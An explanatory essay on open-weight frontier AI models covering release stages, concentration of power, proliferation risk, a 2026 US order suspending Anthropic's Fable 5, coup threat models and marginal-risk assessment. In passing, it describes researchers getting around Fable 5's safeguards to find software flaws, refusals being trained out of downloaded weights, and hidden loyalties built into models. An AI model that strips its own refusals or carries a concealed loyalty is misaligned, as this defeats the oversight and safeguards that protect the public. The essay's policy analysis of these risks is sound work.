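# Open release of frontier AI models and international evaluation and monitoring

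## Open weights, closed models and the risks on each side

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves, and whoever has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a website, app or programming interface (API) that the developer controls. Most of the argument about open release concerns frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time or close to it. Supporters of open release want to keep a few companies or states from controlling the technology. Critics fear that open release gives dangerous capabilities to people nobody can supervise.

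Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, publishes the largest open-weight model so far, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Training such a model is expensive, but copying its weights only takes a large disk. The model is also close to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 it was at the level where Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had been 93 days earlier.

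The press often calls open-weight models "open source", but most developers release less than that term implies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training data and code, which developers usually withhold. Analysts for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the formal definition of open-source AI, and none included the account of its training data that the definition requires. These omissions matter less to the dispute about release than they might seem to, because a person can use or alter a model with only its weights.

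### What a download allows

The simplest use of open weights is to run the model on one's own machines, with no account and no record on anyone else's server. A hospital can keep its patients' files in the building, and a company can use the same version for years. The owner of a copy can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples to improve it at a task or remove an unwanted behavior. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the data and computing used in the original training. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that AI Singapore fine-tuned Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, to make a model for Southeast Asian languages. Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their weights, now holds more than 170,000 models built from Qwen, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告*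 (2026).

Open weights are free to download, but running a large model takes a lot of compute, the processing power needed to train or run a model, and this is the practical limit. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, needs at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 excluding servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is seven times as large. If each weight takes up one byte, it needs about twenty of the bigger chips that the paper prices at $32,000 each, or about $640,000 in total. Compression can reduce the cost, and some small models trained to imitate large ones run on a personal computer, with some loss of ability.

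Most people who want the full-sized model rent it instead of running it themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a ranking by an independent testing firm, lists Databricks and more than a dozen other companies besides Moonshot as hosts of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Cost therefore keeps most individuals from running the strongest open-weight models on their own computers, but it does much less to stop a government, a firm or a well-funded criminal group.

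### From internal use to free download

Between a model that never leaves the laboratory and one that anybody can copy there is a range of access:

- **Internal use.** Only the developer's staff run the model. Outsiders may not know that it exists, and Raschka's comparison leaves such models out for that reason.
- **Selected outsiders.** The developer lets in chosen testers, researchers or customers.
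- **A public service.** Anyone may use the model through a chat page or an API. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, or show them the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, while the weights stay where they are.
- **Downloadable weights**, usually under a licence that sets conditions.
- **Everything.** A public consortium in Switzerland has published a national model's weights together with its data and training code.

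A developer can offer the same model in more than one way. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon did this with Ergo in December 2026, letting customers rent the model on Amazon's cloud or download it from Hugging Face. A developer can also widen access in steps, using the evidence from each step to decide whether to take the next. This is usually called staged release.

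At every stage of release up to and including a public service, the model runs on machines that the developer controls or rents. After launch, the developer can therefore monitor what people ask for, slow or block a customer's access, change the model at short notice, and repair safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harmful use, either in the model itself, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests, or in the service around it, such as a filter that scans questions and answers. The developer loses most of these abilities once it publishes the model's weights.

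| What the developer can do after launch | Closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Watch how people use the model | Yes, in the records of its own service | Only for customers who still choose that service |
| Limit or ban a user | Yes, at any time | No; the user runs a copy or goes to another host |
| Repair a safeguard | Yes, for all users at once | It can post a repaired version, which nobody has to install |
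| Withdraw the model | Yes | It can delete its own download page; the copies remain |
| Enforce its terms of use | Yes, by closing accounts | Only by legal action against users it can find |

The last row is weaker in practice than on paper. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used the models for military purposes anyway.

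Developers have imperfect control over closed models too. Users find prompts that get around the safeguards, and thieves steal access keys. But unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the developer of a closed model can fix such a problem for every user once it is discovered.

### Why release is irreversible

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Once strangers have copies, they can pass them on indefinitely, and a developer who learns a year later that the model is good at something dangerous cannot recall those copies.

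DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer that has long published its weights, conceded much of this in a risk policy it posted on 3 December 2026. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged that its control drops sharply after publication and that the protections on its own service do not come with the download. By the next day the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. Reporters kept quoting it from copies other people had saved, and withdrawn weights would remain available in the same way.

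A developer who holds a model back too cautiously can still publish it the next year, but one who publishes too early cannot undo the release. This is an argument for caution, though a limited one, because waiting also has drawbacks. The people who would have used the model go without it in the meantime, and a developer who has grown used to selling access may never publish it.

Users also want open weights in large part because they are permanent. Solaiman and colleagues note that a service can change its model without notice, while a local copy stays the same and does not depend on anyone else. In announcing Ergo, Amazon (2026) said it was responding to customers who had asked for this kind of control.

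### One act, two risks

Concentration risk is the danger that a few companies, states or people gain economic, political or military power over others through exclusive control of AI. Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities to actors who could not otherwise have had them. Releasing weights affects both because a developer can use the powers in the table above either to prevent misuse or to gain power over others. A company that can ban a terrorist from using its model can also ban a competitor, a newspaper or another country's civil service. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer stop any of them from using the model.

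Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) makes a blunt case against closed models, accusing Western companies of building an oligopoly that monopolises the benefits of AI. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in this argument, since Chinese firms lead in open weights and gain customers from the comparison. That interest does not invalidate the worry, which also applies to China. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that the wide adoption of Chinese open-weight models may change which countries rely on which for their technology.

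The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to IISD's summary, finds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when a model is open-weight. The risk that matters in a release is the marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools and models already allow. For a weak model, that may be close to nothing. Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by mid-2025, but they caution against reading this as proof of safety. Their caution seems right for future models, though the lack of such misuse is at least some evidence of safety for models that people had already used for years.

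The diffusion of AI is the spread of its capabilities to anyone, and proliferation is the harmful part of that spread. Mozilla's examples of the beneficial part include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone.

Neither of those examples needs a frontier model, and most of the models people download are small. On Hugging Face, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads where the size is known, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). A rule that covered only the most capable models would leave nearly all of this use unaffected. It would not settle the conflict, though, because free access to small models, such as one that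 recognises cassava disease, does not address the fear that a few companies or states will hold the strongest AI by themselves.

### Who publishes the strongest open weights

Nine of the leading developers are Chinese. The table lists them first, ordered by Artificial Analysis's November 2026 ranking of their best models' general ability, followed by the main developers outside China. Model sizes for several developers in the second group come from Artificial Analysis's wider list, *开放权重模型比较*.

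| Developer | Country | Leading open-weight model | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | 774 billion |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | 552 billion |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 753 billion |
| InclusionAI | China | Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 billion |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion |
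| StepFun | China | Step 5 Preview | 600 billion |
| MiniMax | China | M3.1-Flash | 428 billion |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | 1.1 trillion |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion |
| Reflection | United States | Beam 1.0 | 501 billion |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 | 1.1 trillion |
| Institute of Foundation Models | United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon | 375 billion |

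The ranking of open-weight models changes within weeks. Mistral published the weights for Large 4 at the end of October, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and it immediately ranked first among the American models. The Chinese lead has been steadier. In July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, were all open-weight and all Chinese, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). 腾讯科技 also reports Hugging Face's finding that most of the very large open models from the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

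Open releases are harder to limit because the developers are in different countries. A US ban would bind Amazon but not the Chinese company Moonshot, and American users could still download Moonshot's weights.

### What a regime would have to do

Three activities come up in nearly every proposal for international control, and people often blur them.

Evaluation is testing what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. For example, a laboratory might have a model try to break into a practice computer network and record how far it gets. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the informative test is one run without the safeguards of the developer's service, because people who download the model will run it without them.

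Monitoring is the continuing observation of training, distribution, use and harm. For example, an office might count how many people each month download versions of a model with the refusals removed. This tells the office what is happening after the model's release, when testing has ended.

Verification is checking that a party to an agreement is doing what it promised. Suppose two governments agree that no developer in either country will publish a model until outside testers have confirmed that it falls short of a red line, a level of capability or risk at which the governments have ruled out publication. An inspector who compares the published file with the one the testers examined is verifying that promise. Özcan and colleagues found very little verification in 2025. Companies wrote their own safety frameworks, outsiders could not check whether anyone followed them, and one company could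 freely publish a model that another would have judged too dangerous to release.

An international regime that tried to reduce proliferation while keeping the benefits of diffusion would have to act mostly before a release, when only a model's developers have seen it, because nobody can recall published weights. It would need the cooperation of at least China and the United States. Whoever had the authority to block a release would also hold some of the exclusive control over AI that open release is supposed to break up.

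## Whether releasing weights spreads power

The power that supporters of open release want to keep out of a few hands covers several things, and publishing weights does much more about some of them than about others. Four kinds of concentration are worth separating:

- **Market power.** A few firms charge high prices or dictate terms because their customers have nowhere else to go.
- **Dependence on a supplier.** A company, hospital or government has built its work around a model that somebody else can switch off or change.
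- **Seizure of political power.** A small group uses AI to take over a state, or to stay in office after it should have left.
- **Military superiority.** One state's AI gives its armed forces a decisive advantage over everyone else's.

AI companies can compete with each other without making their customers independent. Ten companies might compete fiercely on price but all answer to the same government, so a foreign customer would benefit from a healthy market and still depend on that government.

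### The argument in four premises

The case for release takes the same form whichever kind of power is at stake:

1. Exclusive control of a strong model gives a party power over others.
2. Publishing weights gives the others a comparable model.
3. The others have the compute and the skill to use it.
4. Their use of it checks the first party's power.

Open release spreads power only if all four conditions hold. If any one fails, the balance of power stays roughly the same, though release may still be worthwhile because people can study the model and keep their data local.

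Few people dispute that exclusive control of a model can give power, but how much depends on what the model does. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and having the best version gives nobody power over others. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to illustrate a performance ceiling, a point beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Exclusive control matters most far below such a ceiling, especially where two sides compete for the same prize. In securities trading or a lawsuit, the side with a slightly better model can win nearly everything.

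### Whether outsiders get a comparable model

Capabilities spread even if nobody publishes anything, because training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues worked out what this does to the distance between leaders and followers. They write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* spent on training it:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The inner function, *f*ₕ, turns dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function, *f*ₐ, turns operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Progress in either has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less to reach. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given sum buys a better model.

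Suppose efficiency improves tenfold. A model that cost $1 billion to train now costs $100 million, so a second-tier firm can afford to match what the leader had before. But the leader's $1 billion now buys what would earlier have cost $10 billion. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will tend to discover new capabilities first and can keep their lead while the old capabilities spread. The leaders have also raised their spending faster than anyone else and increasingly keep their algorithmic discoveries to themselves, both of which favor them.

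Published weights let followers avoid the cost of training, which for leading models runs to hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But followers catch up only to the model that was published. If the leader published its best model, the gap would close that day. Nearly all of today's strong releases, however, come from developers some way behind the leader. Raschka's comparison put the best open-weight model about three months behind Anthropic's public models, which is close enough for most customers.

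However, the leaders keep their best models private. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they offer. One of Anthropic's unreleased models produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Staff have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. If that happened, outsiders could no longer measure how far behind they were. They might also fall further behind, because some of them learn from public models' answers.

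This objection weakens the argument about political and military power more than the argument about markets, because a company has to sell something to profit from a model. Mills reports that some people favor keeping the frontier model in-house and selling only products made with it, for science, mathematics or office work. Customers could then compare prices for the products, but no rival could download or rent anything equivalent to the model behind them.

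### Whether they have the compute to use it

Suppose two parties hold the same weights. Party A has 1,000,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and party B has 10,000. The model is the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so each running copy needs about twenty accelerators. Both parties want to search 50,000 computer programs for security flaws, and one copy takes a day to search each program.

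| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of the accelerators at $32,000 each | $32 billion | $320 million |
| Copies running at once | 50,000 | 500 |
| Time to search all 50,000 programs | 1 day | 100 days |

Suppose A can run 50,000 copies of a released model and B can run 500, with identical weights. How much the gap matters depends on the job. If B is a ministry that wants to translate documents and answer its staff's questions, 500 copies may be plenty, and A's extra copies don't make them less useful. Before the release, B had none. When many copies work on the same question, they start to duplicate each other's work. If useful output grew only with the square root of the number of copies, A would get ten times as much as B, instead of a hundred times.

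If A is looking for flaws to attack and B for flaws to repair, the ratio of their compute matters a great deal. A finishes on the first day, when B has covered 1% of the programs. B would do better to search only the few hundred programs it runs itself, which it could finish in a day. A defender with less compute can sometimes keep up this way if it has less to protect than the attacker has to search. Otherwise, B stays far behind A even though they have identical weights.

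A can also use its spare copies for AI research. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader might use capable models as automated workers to improve its chips and algorithms, which would extend its lead in models as well. So even if a release gives A and B the same model, A's advantage in compute can give it a better one a year later, which it has no reason to share.

Skill is a smaller obstacle than hardware. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, found that a layer of intermediaries had emerged to compress and repackage other people's models. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Ordinary users can therefore rely on others for much of the expertise, but chips are harder to get. The mean size of a downloaded model rose to about 20 billion weights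 in 2025, but the median was only 406 million, so a minority with a lot of hardware was running the large models.

### Market power and the July 2026 letter

The fullest recent statement of the competition argument is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signers and read it as an attempt to prevent American limits on open-weight models. The signers argue that a firm that can download a strong model does not have to train one or pay frontier prices for routine work. Many firms can then build and sell products based on the same model, which creates competition among developers, cloud companies, chip makers and application makers. A customer with its own copy can also move its data and adapted model to another provider, so no provider can lock it in.

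This is plainly right for the companies that host models. The hosts of Kimi K3.1 Pro all offer the same weights, so a host that charges far above the running cost will lose customers to another. Open models also limit the price of closed ones, because customers will pay only as much extra for a closed model as its extra quality is worth to them. The signers' claim about chips has some support too. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, observes that open weights give Chinese chip makers a model to tune their hardware for.

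Longpre and colleagues offer the best measurements of how the market for open models itself has changed. One measure they use is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares. Four equal firms score 0.25, but if one has 70% and the others 10% each, the score is 0.52. Concentration fell steeply by this and other measures after 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion drew thousands of volunteers into adapting models. Google, Meta and OpenAI had accounted for 40–60% of downloads before then, but their share became marginal.

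Concentration began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together took 14% of the year's downloads, and China's share overtook that of the United States, 17.1% to 15.8%. Congressional investigators later put the Chinese share at 41% over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), though the two counts may differ in how they attribute adapted models. The old leaders lost their position, but new ones may be forming, so openness does not by itself keep a market dispersed.

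Download counts are also a poor guide to revenue. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, even though open models cost a sixth as much to deploy. Those figures predate the strong releases of 2026, but they suggest that a cheap and adequate alternative can exist for some time without taking much of the leaders' income.

The signers have money at stake. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that downloaded models run on, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the servers. When models are free, customers have more to spend on both. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator have stakes in start-ups that would otherwise pay a frontier developer for each request. DoorDash, the food delivery company, used Chinese open-weight models in its own operations. Anthropic, which makes its money by selling access to closed models,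 did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded three days later by warning about authoritarian governments and misuse.

The signers would like models to become cheap and interchangeable, while several of the largest signers own the scarce hardware that models run on. A chip maker's interest in cheap models explains this preference, but it does not make the argument wrong, since the chip maker's customers gain from cheap models too. To their credit, the signers also ask the government to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, which would be unnecessary if releasing weights were enough to spread power.

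The signers' other main argument is that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". If one provider has a breach or an outage, everyone who depends on it is affected at once. Open weights reduce the risk from outages because no single party can switch off every copy, but they offer less protection against hidden flaws. A weakness in Qwen, for example, may survive in many of the models built from it, which have other names and owners who do not know their origin. Outsiders are more likely to find such a weakness when they can examine the weights, but each owner then has to install the repair.

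### Dependence on a supplier: the June 2026 order

Six weeks before the letter, a US government order showed how quickly customers can lose access to a closed model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, was for selected partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and required the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both versions, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

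The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic shut out everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check a user's nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the model.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find them too. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as the Commerce Secretary put it in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic also promised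 to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and compute for testing them.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) adds that OpenAI, at the government's request, had released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers the week before. So a customer who switched to OpenAI, the other leading American developer, would not have got its newest model either. The two companies competed hard but were subject to the same government, so competition could limit their market power without ending their customers' dependence.

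A hospital in Munich that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would have noticed no change on 12 June, because nobody could have cut off its copy remotely. The four premises seem to hold for this kind of power. The hospital already has a model, it needs only enough compute for its own work, and it does not have to outdo anyone to be safe from a cut-off.

It is less clear how much open weights would have protected Fable 5's customers. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, and Axios described the best Chinese open-weight models of the time as rivals to Opus 4.8. Customers who lost Fable 5 could therefore get roughly the same level of ability from Opus 4.8 as from an open-weight model. An open-weight copy would have been useful if the government had cut off all of Anthropic's models, or all American ones. The risk of such a cutoff can make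 a copy worth having even in years when none happens.

Running an open-weight model on rented machines gives weaker protection than running it on machines the user owns. The US government could order American cloud companies to stop serving foreigners as easily as it ordered Anthropic to do so. But a customer that was cut off could move the same weights, with all its adaptations, to a host in another country, whereas a customer of a closed model would have to start again with a different model.

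Publishing Fable 5 itself would have ruled out the cut-off, but it would also have kept Anthropic from giving every user the new filter.

### Whether open release creates dependence of its own

In *Beijing's AI Playbook*, published on 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argue nearly the opposite of the July letter. They warn that American companies are becoming dependent on China through open-weight models, which they compare to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

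Some analysts describe dependence on Chinese models as a deliberate Chinese policy. China's government has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which low prices bring users, the users' work improves the models, and better models bring more users. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites a rise in Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later, though Longpre and colleagues caution that OpenRouter's customers are not typical.

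The committees' own case studies, as described in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), are more mixed. Airbnb handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with customised Qwen models, but it runs them on servers in the United States and has never paid Alibaba. DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was built into a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Unlike a carrier with Huawei masts, which needed spare parts and maintenance from Huawei, DoorDash needs nothing from a Chinese developer to keep its current models running. If a developer changes its terms for the next version, the copies already downloaded are unaffected.

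DoorDash cannot get the next version from the old copy. A business that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep getting new models from whoever publishes them. The chairmen report that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Chinese developers also need foreign revenue. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, from Asia Society, says that text models and general assistants earn little inside China and that an increasing share of the developers' revenue comes from abroad. This gives developers a reason to keep foreign users and to start charging them.

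Customers who rely on a developer for future versions are still dependent, but much less so than customers of a service that can stop the same day. They have months to find another model, and there are now American, French and Emirati ones. The committees' worry about origin seems harder to answer. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's, and the public learned of this only because an independent developer noticed. A buyer who does not know which model a product uses cannot judge whose choices shaped its answers or plan to replace the model.

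Publishing also gives the publisher a less direct kind of influence. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before China launched a new international organisation for AI cooperation, and argues that Beijing's bid to lead on AI rules would gain little support without such models. A release can thus enable thousands of users to run AI while also giving its country of origin more say in international AI governance.

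### Seizure of political power

The danger of a political takeover has the least to do with prices. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the observation that people who seize a state have always needed many others to help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the offices running, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would no longer need the cooperation of people who might say no. The three researchers describe three ways in which this could come about:

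- Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a model that many institutions then adopt.
- A small group could have exclusive access to abilities that help in a coup, such as hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning.

Publishing weights most directly affects exclusive access. If a legislature, the courts, newspapers and the opposition have a model as good as the plotters', they can use it to detect the plot, defend their networks and plan a response. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favor sharing powerful capabilities among several parties so that none has them alone. A developer could do this without publishing the weights, for example by giving a parliament an account to use the model.

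The June order shows what is wrong with the account. A government cut off a leading model within an evening, and people trying to take over a government would have good reason to do the same to their opponents. An institution that is supposed to restrain the executive should not depend on a service that the executive can stop. A parliament with its own copy of the weights, on its own machines, is in a stronger position, and this is perhaps the best political argument for open weights. The argument assumes that the parliament bought the machines beforehand and that the plotters are not using one of the stronger models that companies keep unreleased. The people best placed to misuse such a model work at the company that has it or in the government that supervises the company, and they would still have it after an older model was released.

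Releasing weights has mixed effects on the risk of secret loyalties. Outside researchers can study a published model in ways that a chat page does not allow, but nobody has a dependable method for finding a well-hidden loyalty among trillions of parameters. A published model could also spread a hidden loyalty to thousands of organisations. Open weights do almost nothing against an openly loyal AI army, because the leader would still control the drones even if citizens had a copy of the model that flies them.

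Release also helps people plotting a coup in one way. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to assist in a coup. The developer of a closed model can enforce this and watch for attempts, but anyone with the weights can train the refusal away. This may matter little for a tiny group with few chips, but for a general or a minister with a state data centre, it removes one of the refusals that might have prevented a coup.

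### Military superiority

Armed forces want weights for the same reason as hospitals, but their need is greater because they cannot send secret plans to a foreign company's server or risk losing their model in a crisis. The Jamestown Foundation points out that a military with the weights can run the model offline on classified data, without a foreign provider. The House committees found a Chinese military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet, and a tender for a cyber training facility that required DeepSeek's models.

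This gives a small country much more independence but adds far less to its relative strength, because the larger power has the same model. The compute example applies fully here, and a military also needs sensors, weapons and trained people. Whether the weaker side can defend itself depends on whether a given ability favors attack or defense. Pilz and colleagues suggest that strong models could find and close security holes before weaker models exploit them, but they expect biotechnology to favor the attacker, since even an excellent model might not find a cure for an agent that a somewhat weaker one designed. In that field, giving both sides the same model makes them more dangerous to each other without making either safer.

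Publication also changes how the rivals behave before any war. Bostrom considered this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), years before anyone published a large language model's weights. He expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, but he worried about the period when very advanced AI is close. Openness about code and science narrows the gap between the leader and the rest, which makes it less likely that one developer will dominate everyone else but also gives the leader less time to spare. A developer with a twelve-month lead can spend six months on safety and still come first, but one with a three-month lead cannot. In a close enough race, the winner may be whoever skips every precaution that causes delay.

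Bostrom's argument only partly applies to open weights. A rival that downloads a finished model gets its abilities at once but does not necessarily learn how to train the next one. It can still study the model, build on it and generate training data with it, so some of the narrowing he described happens.

Countries that are behind have the most to gain from that narrowing, which fits who publishes today. The Jamestown Foundation reports that leading Chinese founders put their country roughly two years behind the United States because of a shortage of compute, and it sees China's support for open weights partly as a way to make up for that shortage. It also finds Beijing moving towards a system in which developers freely release basic models, frontier models go through a security review, and the most sensitive models stay in China. If policy is heading that way, Chinese developers will publish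 their best work while China is trying to catch up and will have less reason to do so once it has.

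## What a released model adds to an attacker's means

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, including criminals and terrorists. How much harm follows depends partly on what those people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) therefore proposes a framework for measuring the marginal risk of open models, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technologies such as web search.

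The expected harm from one type of attacker is the number who try, *n*, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, *p*, times the harm a success does, *h*. The marginal risk of a release is the change in that product, added up over all types of attacker:

marginal risk = Σ (*n*′*p*′*h*′ − *nph*)

Primed values describe the world with the release, and unprimed values describe the same world without it. Nobody can estimate these values with much confidence for a rare catastrophe. Still, a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not by itself measure marginal risk, because it leaves out what attackers could do without the model.

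### Six steps, two threats

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from computer security. The table applies its six steps to one biological and one cyber threat.

| Step | A small group tries to produce a known pathogen | A criminal gang looks for flaws in other people's software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | A few people with little laboratory experience or money | A few people who can program and want a ransom within weeks |
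| 2. Existing risk without open models | Much of the information is public; materials and practical skill are harder to get | Free tools already automate part of the search, and one good flaw is enough |
| 3. Existing defenses | Controls on materials, and screening of orders by companies that make DNA | Repairs, rewards for people who report flaws, several layers of security |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Trials that compare people who have the model with people who do not | Tests against existing tools, and records of real attacks |
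| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Hard, since a treatment may not exist | Easier, since defenders can run the same model, though they must then install the repairs |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Whether practical skill remains an obstacle | Whether defenders repair faster than attackers search |

Studies of misuse often skip some of the steps. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven and found the analysis incomplete in six. They considered those six insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. In their own two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had already used open image models to make such images, could tune the models to depict a particular person, and could run them on a phone or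 laptop.

The earlier assessment of cyber risk is now dated. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with an open model. By June 2026, Anthropic could defend Fable 5 on grounds of marginal risk, because the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. The next published model will therefore be compared with models that anyone can already download and use to find flaws.

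How much a model adds therefore depends on the baseline. A new model may add a lot compared with a search engine but nothing compared with last month's open-weight model. Closed models are also a difficult baseline. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they are safe, because users get around their safeguards and because a request to find a flaw looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that without a shared picture of the attacker, each study measures the change from a different baseline.

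### Which attackers gain most

Suppose a released model would raise a state weapons program's chance of success per attempt from 90% to 91%, and that of a small group without experts from 1% to 4%. The state would still be far more dangerous, but the release would add more to each small group's chances than to the state's, and there are more small groups than states. If 50 such groups each tried once, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.5 to 2.

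A state that can train its own frontier model gains very little from a released one, because it could have built the same tool and already employs the experts. Other states gain more, especially for hacking. A small group that has the time and motive and lacks only knowledge could gain the most. Tests of models cannot show whether many such groups exist.

Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, is meant to describe attackers precisely enough to design tests around them. It has six attributes, five with five tiers and one with four, which allows 12,500 combinations. Zhang works through two profiles, one of a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who acts alone and one of a criminal group of five.

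| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Lone researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into existing services | Extends what anyone thought possible | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None | Mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organization | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
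| Infrastructure | What the public can get | Large permanent facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
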